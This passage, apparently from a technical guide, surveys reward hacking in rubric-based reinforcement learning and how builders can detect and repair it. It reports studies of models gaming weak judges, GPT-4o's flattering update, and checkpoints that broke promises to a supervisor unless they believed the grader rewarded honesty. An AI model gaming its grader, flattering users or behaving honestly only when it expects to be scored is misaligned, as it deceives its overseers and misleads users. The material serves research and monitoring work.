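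Yang and colleagues didn't interpret the size of the gap between the two judges' scores, because one judge may be stricter than the other. A fixed difference in strictness moves a whole curve up or down, but it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. A judge whose errors change as the policy changes could still mislead them, so they also looked at the disputed criteria and at the answers, which had become more like templates.

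Their remedy is to leave a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, omitting the same ones for every response to a prompt. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing on many steps. Late in the science run, the stronger judge's score averaged 57.4% with about half the criteria left out and 50.4% with all of them. But the run with all the criteria had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it then would have gained more than leaving criteria out did.

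### How Scale AI tests the judge

A falling second score shows that something is wrong, but the builder still has to decide whether to replace the judge or rewrite the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) uses stronger models to test each one. The models mark the same responses against the same rubric to test the judge, and compare responses without the rubric to test the rubric itself.

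The team, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical prompts and, separately, on science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which are less likely to share the same quirks because they come from three different companies. The panel was not used in training. On medical responses from before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

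The exploitation rate is the share of newly earned credit that the panel rejects. The team calculated it as follows:

1. Every 25 training steps, the policy answers the same 300 test prompts.
2. The training judge marks the answers, and a program lists each criterion that the judge credits now but did not credit at the previous check.
3. The panel marks the same criteria. A new credit counts as wrong only if all three models reject it.
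4. The program divides the weight of the wrong credits by the weight of all the new ones.

Suppose the hospital's judge has, since the last check, newly credited one letter with explaining the stroke risk (weight 5) and another with saying when to call an ambulance (weight 3). If all three panel members find no ambulance advice, the exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. If at least one of them finds it, the rate is zero.

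| Run | Share of new credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong judge | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong judge | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

An inconsistent judge also gives wrong new credits, even if the policy hasn't changed. A rise in the rate of these credits is therefore better evidence of reward hacking than the level of the rate. In medicine, the rate also rose by about 25 points when the team trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a bigger policy doesn't solve the problem.

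The weak judge did help at first. The panel's own score for the medical run rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. HealthBench scores, which came from a different grader, followed a similar path:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2143 | 0.2143 |
| 200 | 0.2925 | 0.3029 |
| 350 | 0.2847 | 0.3190 |
| 450 | 0.2773 | 0.3159 |

Mahmoud and colleagues also used a language model to classify the 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response implied or left out. In the other 29%, the response covered the right topic but not the specific point. For example, a judge might accept "atrial fibrillation can be serious" as an explanation of the stroke risk. The weak judge made about seven times as many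 errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria before training is therefore worthwhile with either judge.

The panel may have been wrong to reject some of the 15% to 21% of credits that it did. On a separate set of about 6,400 marks by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and failures equal weight. The strong training judge scored just over 80, so the experts' marks don't show that the panel is more accurate.

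### The self-internalization gap

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge, only the probabilities that the policy assigns to text:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten responses to each test question.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token of each response, with the rubric still in the prompt.
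3. Calculate it again for the same response with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3, and average over all the responses.

The gap is normally negative because the policy is more likely to write these responses when it has the rubric. If the average log-probability is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has learned to write without the rubric more like it does with it.

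Across the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judges' scores were still rising at or near the end. A builder could therefore stop training when the gap stops closing. Measuring the gap requires access to the policy's probabilities, which the hospital would have for an open model but may not have for a rented one.

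The method works only if the responses in step 1 are good, and according to the panel, they were. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions, about twice the trained model's best score without the rubric. A builder should try putting a rubric in the prompt before training a model. The hospital can't write new criteria for every patient, but it can include general criteria about tone, emergency advice and invented facts.

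The gap can't reveal an incomplete rubric, because the responses it uses as a target come from the same rubric.

### When the rubric is the problem

In the second comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the model from the strong-judge medical run against the original model. The same three panel models judged the pairs with and without the rubric. They chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% without it.

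The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, held 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content held 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Criteria for safety disclaimers showed the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Responses also became almost three times as long.

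The number of false claims rose along with the presence scores, but the proportion of claims that were false did not. Longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. A model trained this way to write patient letters might make more mistakes per letter even if its sentences were no less accurate.

Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. The judges without the rubric were told to rate conciseness, pay special attention to false claims, and prefer a short, accurate response to a longer one with several errors. These are reasonable priorities for medical advice, but they put a long-winded model at a disadvantage. The drop in the trained model's overall rating also varied with the questions. It was 0.24 on HealthBench prompts and 1.02 on the team's own test prompts.

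Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the models they use as a reference may share blind spots with the judges they are testing. They trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. Their analysis of the rubrics is correlational, so showing that missing penalties caused the decline would require changing the balance of criteria and training again.

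Using a strong judge instead of a weak one still reduced the loss in overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. A builder who sees this pattern should add criteria for what a good letter leaves out, such as unnecessary tests, repeated warnings and claims that the patient's record doesn't support. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

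### How quickly a policy finds a shortcut

Nobody knows exactly when reward hacking begins in ordinary training, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known faults in the reward. One judge gave an ordinary rubric score. A second judge looked for a feature such as self-praise or particular words, and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. The team dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the difference between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature were both large enough.

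Hacking began in six of the eight runs, as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It began earlier when the feature already tended to accompany good answers in the first 60 steps. Suppose the hospital's judge overrates letters with warm closing phrases. If the better early letters also happen to contain them, training will reinforce the phrases along with the quality, and the policy will start exploiting them sooner. The builder can check for this by counting suspicious features in high-scoring and low-scoring letters early in training.

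In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40% more common in the 100 steps after hacking began, so checking every few hundred steps is not often enough.

The choice of held-out evaluation also matters. After one model learned to praise its own answers, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while the score of a model trained without the planted fault rose to 33.3. On Arena-Hard, which uses a model judge, the self-praising model's score rose from 10.3 to 10.5. The team suspects that Arena-Hard's judge rewarded some of the same habits.

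### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

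Adding a reward can weaken the others even if their weights stay the same. If a builder has a primary reward with a weight of 1 and adds a user-rating reward with a weight of 0.25, the primary reward's share of the total weight falls from 100% to 80%. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the policy now gains from agreeing with users in cases where the two rewards conflict.

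OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation that could confirm or dismiss their concern, and it decided to rely on the offline evaluations and the A/B test.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI's measures in such tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on ratings of the same kind. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well. For the same reason, the hospital shouldn't reward letters for patients' satisfaction scores and then use a satisfaction survey as its independent check.

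OpenAI now says it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even if they are hard to measure and the A/B test looks good. It has also begun adding sycophancy evaluations to its review process.

### Models that follow the grader

A policy can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and base its behaviour on that belief. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. A model can hack its reward without reward-seeking, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit, without representing the grader at all. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly for as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour, so its outputs alone may not reveal that it is reward-seeking.

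The study therefore changes the model's beliefs and measures what happens:

1. Researchers generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a set with the preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often each uses the style.

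If the first copy uses the style in 70% of tasks and the second in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour is 40 percentage points. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how AI models behave, so the copies can't just be imitating an example.

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew as training went on. It grew clearly on two of the four main evaluations, but results on the other two were mixed. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed much less.

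The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before seeing any of the documents. Its behaviour changed because of the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which suggests its honesty depended heavily on that belief.

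The method also picked out models that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. In one based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

These results show why a second judge may not be enough. If the policy can detect that it is being graded and predict what will score well, it may do well on the check and behave differently in use. The results come from coding tasks and from checkpoints that OpenAI never released, so they don't show how common reward-seeking is in a finished model that writes letters.

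*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's short account of the work, recommends auditing checkpoints during training, but few hospitals could fine-tune dozens of copies of a model. Describing a false grader in the prompt is easier, but models sometimes recognise this as a test. A more practical precaution is to make the monitoring prompts look exactly like ordinary patient records, with no mention of scores or graders.

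### Learning a hidden rubric from its scores

Hiding the rubric may not prevent all this, because an agent can learn a judge's preferences from the scores alone. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026), from the company Fulcrum, sets agents this task using poetry. An agent writes instructions that a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses to write poems. Claude Opus 4.6 scores each poem against a rubric that the agent never sees. The agent has a limited budget of scores, called labels, and finally submits one set of instructions to be tested on new topics.

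The team measures success by the percentage of headroom closed, which is similar to the performance gap recovered in the weak-to-strong study. Here 0% is the score with no guidance, and 100% is the score when the instructions include the rubric. An agent can exceed 100% because a model that sees the rubric doesn't always make the best use of it.

One agent, running Claude Fable 5, could use up to 1,000 labels to learn a rubric based on the style of John Milton. It first tried several broad styles, and high Romantic verse scored highest. It then compared the features of high- and low-scoring poems, added the promising ones to its instructions, and ran counter-tests to check that they mattered. The average batch score rose from 3.3 to more than 6. The final instructions, which took 478 labels to develop, scored 6.19 on new topics and closed 91% of the gap.

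Here the judge's score is the goal, so the agent did what it was supposed to do. The same method would exploit a judge's mistakes just as well. If the hospital's judge gives extra marks for bullet points, a capable agent will probably find this out within a few hundred letters. Agents generally did better with more labels, although Fable 5 stopped improving at the largest budget.

Before training a model, a builder can give an agent a few hundred labels and ask it to raise the judge's score by changing only the prompt. Doctors then read the highest-scoring letters. If the doctors dislike them, the builder has found a fault in the judge.

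### A monitoring routine

Before training starts, the hospital should set aside two groups of patient records, one for monitoring and one for a final test, and save the original model's letters for both. It should also write down its stopping rule, so that nobody has to argue for stopping while the score is rising.

During training, it can log the following:

| What to log | How often | Warning sign |
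|---|---|---|
| Training reward, separately for each criterion | Every step | One criterion rises suddenly across many different patients |
| A stronger judge's score on the monitoring letters, using the same rubric | Every 20 to 25 steps | It falls or stays flat while the training reward rises |
| Exploitation rate | Every 20 to 25 steps | It rises over several checks |
| Self-internalization gap, if the policy's probabilities are available | Every 20 to 25 steps | It stops moving towards zero |
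| Length, number of factual claims, and repeated phrases | Every 20 to 25 steps | Letters get longer or more alike |
| Comparison with the original model's letters, without the rubric | Every 100 steps | The original wins more often than before |
| Doctors' comments on a few letters | Every 100 steps | Several doctors dislike something that no score measures |

The stronger judge should come from a different company than the training judge. One stronger judge is enough for routine checks, and the hospital can save a panel of three for checks that look suspicious.

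A single bad check is often noise. In the Scale AI medical run with the weak judge, the panel's scores every 50 steps from step 250 were 0.379, 0.369, 0.379, 0.365 and 0.360. Stopping at the first dip would have lost nothing here, because no later score exceeded 0.379, but in another run it might end training too early. A simple rule is to save every checkpoint, stop after two or three consecutive checks without a new best score from the stronger judge, and go back to the best checkpoint. If the original model starts to win the comparison without the rubric, or doctors find a dangerous error that the judge is rewarding, the hospital should stop immediately, regardless of the other scores.

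The log also helps the hospital choose a repair. If the stronger judge rejects credits that the training judge gave, the hospital needs a better judge or clearer criteria. If both judges agree on the criteria but the letters lose when compared without the rubric, the rubric is missing something. In either case, the hospital should restart training from a checkpoint saved before the problem appeared, since later ones have learned the shortcut.

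Choosing the best of many checkpoints slightly inflates its monitoring score. The hospital should therefore run the chosen checkpoint on the records it saved for the final test, and have doctors compare the new letters with the original model's without knowing which is which. If the two models were equally good, the original would win 26 or more of 40 comparisons only about 4% of the time. If the original does win that many, the hospital should not release the new model, even if every automatic score has improved.

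## Updating the grader as the model improves

Suppose the hospital repairs its rubric and trains again. After a few hundred steps, every letter names the diagnosis, explains the stroke risk and says when to call an ambulance. The rubric no longer separates good letters from better ones, and none of its criteria covers a new problem, which is that the policy now repeats each warning three times. The hospital has to change the grader during training while keeping its standard consistent with what the doctors want.

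### Why a fixed grader wears out

Once the letters in a group all meet a criterion, or all fail it, that criterion no longer affects GRPO's advantages. The remaining criteria then determine which letters training favours, even if those criteria are minor or the judge marks them inconsistently.

New faults are harder to prepare for. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that awards nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful. Another adds that the white solid dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant. Both get full marks, and few people would think to write a criterion for either remark in advance.

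### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, look for missing criteria at every training step:

1. The current policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and an earlier version of the policy writes eight more.
2. A language model compares them in pairs and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into weighted criteria.
3. The model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
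4. A judge scores the responses on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

They also prove a limit on the harm that missing criteria can do:

size of the error in the update ≤ S × W

Here W is the total absolute weight of the missing criteria, and S measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. The proof assumes that the criteria already in the rubric are correct, so it doesn't cover the case where a bad one is added.

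The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the method with fixed rubrics written by people. In the last row, the earlier version is the policy from the previous step.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
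| Plus criteria from pairs | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Comparing pairs worked better than examining one response at a time. But adjusting for length cuts the gain over fixed rubrics on AlpacaEval from 8.6 points to 2.4, and eliminates the fixed rubrics' gain over the starting model. Much of the improvement in the first column therefore seems to come from longer answers.

The research agent *DR Tulu* is graded on permanent and temporary criteria for each question. Before training starts, a model searches the web and writes the permanent ones. In a test with fixed rubrics, the average score was 56.7 when the model had searched first and 55.6 when it had not, which gives some direct support for the research step in DR-Rubric. During training, the model adds temporary criteria based on the policy's latest answers, including penalties for tricks such as copying retrieved text word for word to make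 citations look accurate. A program then drops temporary criteria on which every answer scores the same and keeps those whose scores vary most.

Scores can also vary because the judge is inconsistent. If a share p of the responses passes a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation of the marks is √(p(1 − p)), which is highest when half of them pass. Ranking criteria by standard deviation would therefore put a criterion so vague that the judge marks it at random near the top. Anyone using this rule should have the judge mark the same responses twice and drop any criterion whose marks often change.

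Removing the temporary criteria lowered *DR Tulu*'s scores by up to 2 points on average, and the gap widened as training went on. In the main run, reinforcement learning raised the average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of the gain probably didn't depend on changing the criteria.

### Replacing criteria that every response meets

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces only criteria on which every response in the group gets full marks. A model compares the responses and writes a replacement for one or more of these criteria. The judge then marks the same responses on the replacements before the policy update.

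Suppose the hospital marks each criterion from 0 to 2 and replaces "explains the stroke risk" with "avoids repetition":

| Letter | Explains stroke risk | Says when to call an ambulance | Gives clear dose instructions | Old advantage | Avoids repetition | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | +0.58 | 2 | +1.51 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.90 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1.73 | 1 | −0.90 |
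| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.30 |

Training reinforces letter B's repetition under the old rubric and discourages it under the new one. The hospital could also add the new criterion without removing the old one. The advantages would be the same, because the two extra points for every letter cancel out. Keeping the old criterion requires one more mark per letter, but it protects the hospital if a later policy stops explaining the stroke risk. Tian and colleagues found that their models mostly continued to meet earlier requirements, but the extra mark is still worthwhile for anything safety-related.

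The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts and averaged the results of four training runs. Fixed rubrics for each request gave a score of 71.98 out of 100. Replacement criteria that rewarded a desired quality raised the score to 73.96, and those that penalised an observed flaw raised it to 75.80. Penalties may have worked better because a penalty for repetition, for example, lets the model fix the problem in many ways, while rewarding a particular quality favours one kind of script.

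GPT-5.4 wrote the replacement criteria and graded the final test, so its preferences may have influenced both, though people who compared the scripts blind also preferred the flaw-based version. The team's adaptation of *DR Tulu*'s method scored 70.37, worse than leaving the rubric fixed. This result comes from a competing team and a different task from *DR Tulu*'s, but it shows that an evolving rubric isn't always better than a fixed one.

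### Matching criteria to what the policy can do

In October 2026, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, described CoCA, which also changes criteria that are too hard. The policy answers each request several times normally and several times with the rubric in its prompt. What happens next depends on who meets the criterion:

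| Normal responses | Responses written with the rubric | Action |
|---|---|---|
| All meet it | All meet it | Make the criterion stricter |
| None meet it | None meet it | Relax it to accept partial progress |
| None meet it | Some meet it | Keep it, and teach the policy to do the same without the rubric |
| Some meet it | Any result | Keep it |

Across seven medical, scientific and psychological benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 61.87 with CoCA, 60.41 with the best rival method and 59.36 with fixed rubrics. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 66.41, 65.37 and 63.98. CoCA also trains the policy on its own rubric-guided behaviour, so the gains can't all be attributed to changes in the rubric. The same experiments independently tested Rezaei and colleagues' method, which beat fixed rubrics by only 0.1 points on Qwen3-4B and 1.4 on Qwen3-8B.

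Relaxing a criterion is risky when it describes a minimum standard. If no letter gives the correct dose, the hospital should improve the policy's access to the prescription record rather than accept a nearly correct dose. *RARE* keeps criteria that every response fails, which is the safer default.

New criteria can also be useless. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) test whether a criterion is necessary by generating good responses that violate it, editing them to comply, and comparing the two versions. The hospital could do this with a proposed criterion such as "mentions the patient's next appointment". If doctors don't prefer the edited letters, the criterion would only teach the policy to add a sentence.

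### Revising the whole scoring procedure

Sometimes the criteria are fine but the scoring method needs to change. Suppose letters begin to include invented statistics, and the hospital adds a criterion about supporting evidence. If the judge still gives one overall mark out of ten, a fluent letter with an invented statistic may drop only from 9 to 8. A separate deduction for each invented statistic would lower the score more.

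Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, therefore allow the criteria, the method of marking and the rule for combining marks to change. They represent all three as a small program, which a language model revises during training:

1. Every five training steps, the model reads recent responses and the marks behind each reward, and looks for a fault.
2. If the evidence points to one, it proposes several revisions of the program.
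3. The current program and each revision score the same saved responses.
4. The system adopts the revision that best corrects the fault without disturbing good scores elsewhere. If none does, it keeps the current program.

Scoring the same responses matters because otherwise a change in the average score could come from either the policy or the grader. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three model judges. The reward-hacking column shows how often writing outputs matched patterns that the team defined in advance and hid from the model revising the program.

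| Training | Writing quality | Role-play quality | Reward hacking in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 56.5 | 60.0 | 14.7% |
| EvoRS, changing criteria only | 56.6 | 61.2 | – |
| EvoRS's final program, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 | – |
| Full EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% |

For writing, EvoRS beat the fixed rubric by only half a point, so the drop in reward hacking is the more interesting result. For role-play, it improved on the starting model by almost five points, while all four other methods made the model worse. Using the final program from the start worked badly, which suggests that a grader suited to a trained policy may work poorly for training an untrained one. So a builder can't expect to run the search once and reuse the resulting program.

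The method still depends on recognising a fault. If neither the judge nor the model revising the program notices that a letter is evasive, replaying old letters won't reveal it.

### A model that grades its own answers

These methods all change the judging criteria, but the judge can also fall behind the model it grades. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both policy and judge, so that training might improve both. In each round, Llama 2 70B wrote four responses to each prompt and scored them out of five. The team then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring response over the lowest-scoring one. The newly trained model wrote and scored the responses in the next round.

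| Model | Agreement with human rankings | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human-written answers | 65.1% | – | – |
| Plus examples of judging | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1,092 |
| After one round of self-rewarding | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2,552 |

The judge improved without new human labels, but only by three points. It had already gained 13.6 points from 1,630 judging examples, which the team had filtered to agree with human rankings. Responses also more than doubled in length. The team's own blind comparisons on 50 prompts supported the improvement, but Yuan and colleagues say the length needs more study and that they don't know whether reward hacking can occur in their set-up.

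Later work trains the judging skill directly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also judges its own judgments and learns from the results. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a model to write criticism, and one of the rewards it tests depends on whether the criticism leads to a better revision. Both methods still need a way to decide which judgment or revision is better.

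Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, grades its own responses, and Moonshot updated this grader using K2's results on tasks that a program can check. According to Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website, the model acts as its own critic on tasks such as writing a research report. *Kimi K2*, a researcher's summary of the technical report, says the team first trained the critic on preference data. During reinforcement learning, the critic compared pairs of K2's responses using several rubrics, some written by people. K2 also attempted the checkable tasks, and the team continually updated the critic with the results.

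These updates keep the critic grounded in tasks with clear right and wrong answers. They help with the patient letter only if skill at recognising a correct proof or working program carries over to recognising a kind explanation. K2's benchmark scores reflect its whole training process, so they can't show whether that skill carries over. Moonshot's later report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), focuses on joint training with text and images and on agents that work in parallel.

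### Agents that build their own evaluators

When an agent reorganises files or edits a database, a program can check the result, but someone has to write that program. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write it. From the task instructions, one model invents correct, incorrect and nearly correct results, and another writes an evaluator that tells them apart. The evaluator stays fixed while a search improves how the agent works. Between searches, the system can compare a strong agent's result with a weak agent's result that the evaluator wrongly accepted. It turns an important difference between them into new test cases and revises the evaluator, which must still pass all the old cases.

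The team built evaluators for 30 file-management tasks that already had a reliable external check. The evaluators agreed with that check on all 141 invented results. On 122 unseen results that agents produced, they agreed with it on 113, wrongly accepted three, and wrongly rejected six.

The overall agreement of 93% slightly overstates how reliable the evaluators would be in a loop, because a loop keeps the results that the evaluator accepts. All three false passes were among the 21 results the evaluators accepted from the weaker agent, GLM-5.2, so one in seven of its apparent successes was a failure. The evaluators were still good enough to guide the search. GLM-5.2's genuine successes rose from 6 to 18 out of 30, and Claude's rose from 27 to 30. Revising the evaluators removed all three false passes.

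The models had no access to the external check, but the researchers used it to decide which evaluators were accurate enough to use and to find results that had been wrongly accepted. A builder without such a check would need another way to find those results. The evaluators also need access to the information that determines success. Three of 21 database tasks got no evaluator because the interface didn't show enough of the result. A hospital could use this approach to check that a letter reached the right patient's file, but not to judge the letter's tone.

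*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the external check from the loop. While working on a single task, its system improves the instructions for both the agent that does the work and the evaluator that inspects it. In one example, the evaluator first checked only the labels and headers of a budget spreadsheet. With revised instructions, it read the cells and could check the totals.

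A reviewer with fixed instructions compares the old and new evaluators' reports on the same results, in both orders. The system adopts the new evaluator only if the reviewer prefers its reports both times. New instructions for the agent also need support from a fresh result produced with them, so the agent gets no credit when a better evaluator recognizes a success among its old results.

| Method | Office automation tasks passed | Banking tasks passed |
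|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% |
| Best rival without external feedback | 33.7% | 45.4% |
| Verify by Doing, with a fixed evaluator | 35.4% | 47.1% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% |
| A search that can see the benchmark's scores | 42.6% | 56.4% |

Letting the evaluator change added 1.6 points on one benchmark and 2.4 on the other, about as much as results varied between the three runs. Having the evaluator inspect results with tools added slightly more, 2.7 and 3.5 points. The last row isn't a fair comparison because it optimises the test itself, but it shows how much a reliable score could still improve results.

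### Judging each generation against earlier ones

Lee, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, start from the difficulty that the best available judge of a frontier model's research may be the model itself. In their method, MASS, one model does all the work:

1. It carries out a research task with a team of copies of itself, following written instructions for who does what.
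2. It compares the result with its best earlier one and revises the instructions.
3. It repeats the task several times with the best instructions and ranks the results by pairwise comparison.
4. The researchers fine-tune it on the records of the top-ranked attempts, without the instructions, and the new model starts again.

A stronger model from outside the loop compares the generations at the end. Over two cycles, the trained Qwen3.6-27B's win rate against the original rose from 53.9% to 69.9% on three held-out research tasks. Its reported accuracy as an evaluator rose from 73% to 93%.

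The outside judge was not used to choose the training data, so its verdict is evidence that the model hasn't just learned to satisfy its own peculiar preferences. Comparing each generation directly with the original also guards against preference cycles.

But the judge can't show that the research is correct. If it shares the trained model's bias toward confident writing or long reports, the win rate will rise as that bias grows. A win rate is also relative, so a model that wins 70% of comparisons may still be unfit to use. Three tasks, one each from finance, robotics and pharmacy, are too few to represent open-ended research.

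Lee and colleagues also tested the model on public benchmarks, and report that its score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original model's on four of them. That ratio can rise just because the model uses fewer tokens. If a model scores 50 before and after training but uses 70,000 tokens instead of 100,000, its score per token is about 1.4 times as high.

The experiment also avoids the problem that motivated it, which is how to grade a model when no stronger model exists. Stronger models can judge a 27-billion-parameter model, but the developer of the strongest model would have to rely on slower evidence, such as whether other researchers can reproduce the results.

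### Whether self-grading drifts

The main objection to all self-grading is that a model often makes the same errors when grading as when writing. If it has learned a false claim, it will write that claim, grade it as correct, and be trained to write it more often.

The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a loop in which a response's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. With a penalty of strength 1 for moving away from the current model, each round squares the odds between two responses. Suppose the model advises taking a forgotten tablet at the wrong time in 60% of letters and at the right time in 40%:

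| Round | Share of letters with the wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Start | 60% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 96% |

If the model had started with the right advice in 60% of letters, the same process would have raised that to 96%. Self-grading of this kind reinforces the answer the model already gives most often. It can make a mostly correct model more reliable, but it can't fix an error the model makes consistently.

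A judge that reads the letter and reasons about it can do better than this, because spotting a mistake is sometimes easier than avoiding it. The experiments so far are encouraging but short. Yuan and colleagues' judge agreed with people more after two rounds, and Lee and colleagues' outside judge preferred the model after two cycles. The DR-Rubric model that wrote its own rubrics also seemed to do well at first, but it collapsed by the fourth round.

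Self-grading can also fail when the model sets its own standard. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) has a model write a rubric before each answer and rewards it for meeting that rubric. This gives the model an incentive to write a few trivial criteria, so the system also scores the answer against a rubric from an outside data set.

### Choosing an anchor

An anchor is a source of verdicts that the model being trained can't influence. The experiments use three kinds:

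| Anchor | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | The judging examples in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* | They can cover the quality that people actually want | They are expensive, and old labels describe old outputs |
| Verifiable tasks | Kimi K2's critic | They are plentiful and hard to dispute | Skill at judging them may not carry over to subjective work |
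| Frozen outside judge | The final comparison in MASS | Its standard stays the same between generations | It has its own biases, and a strong policy may outgrow it |

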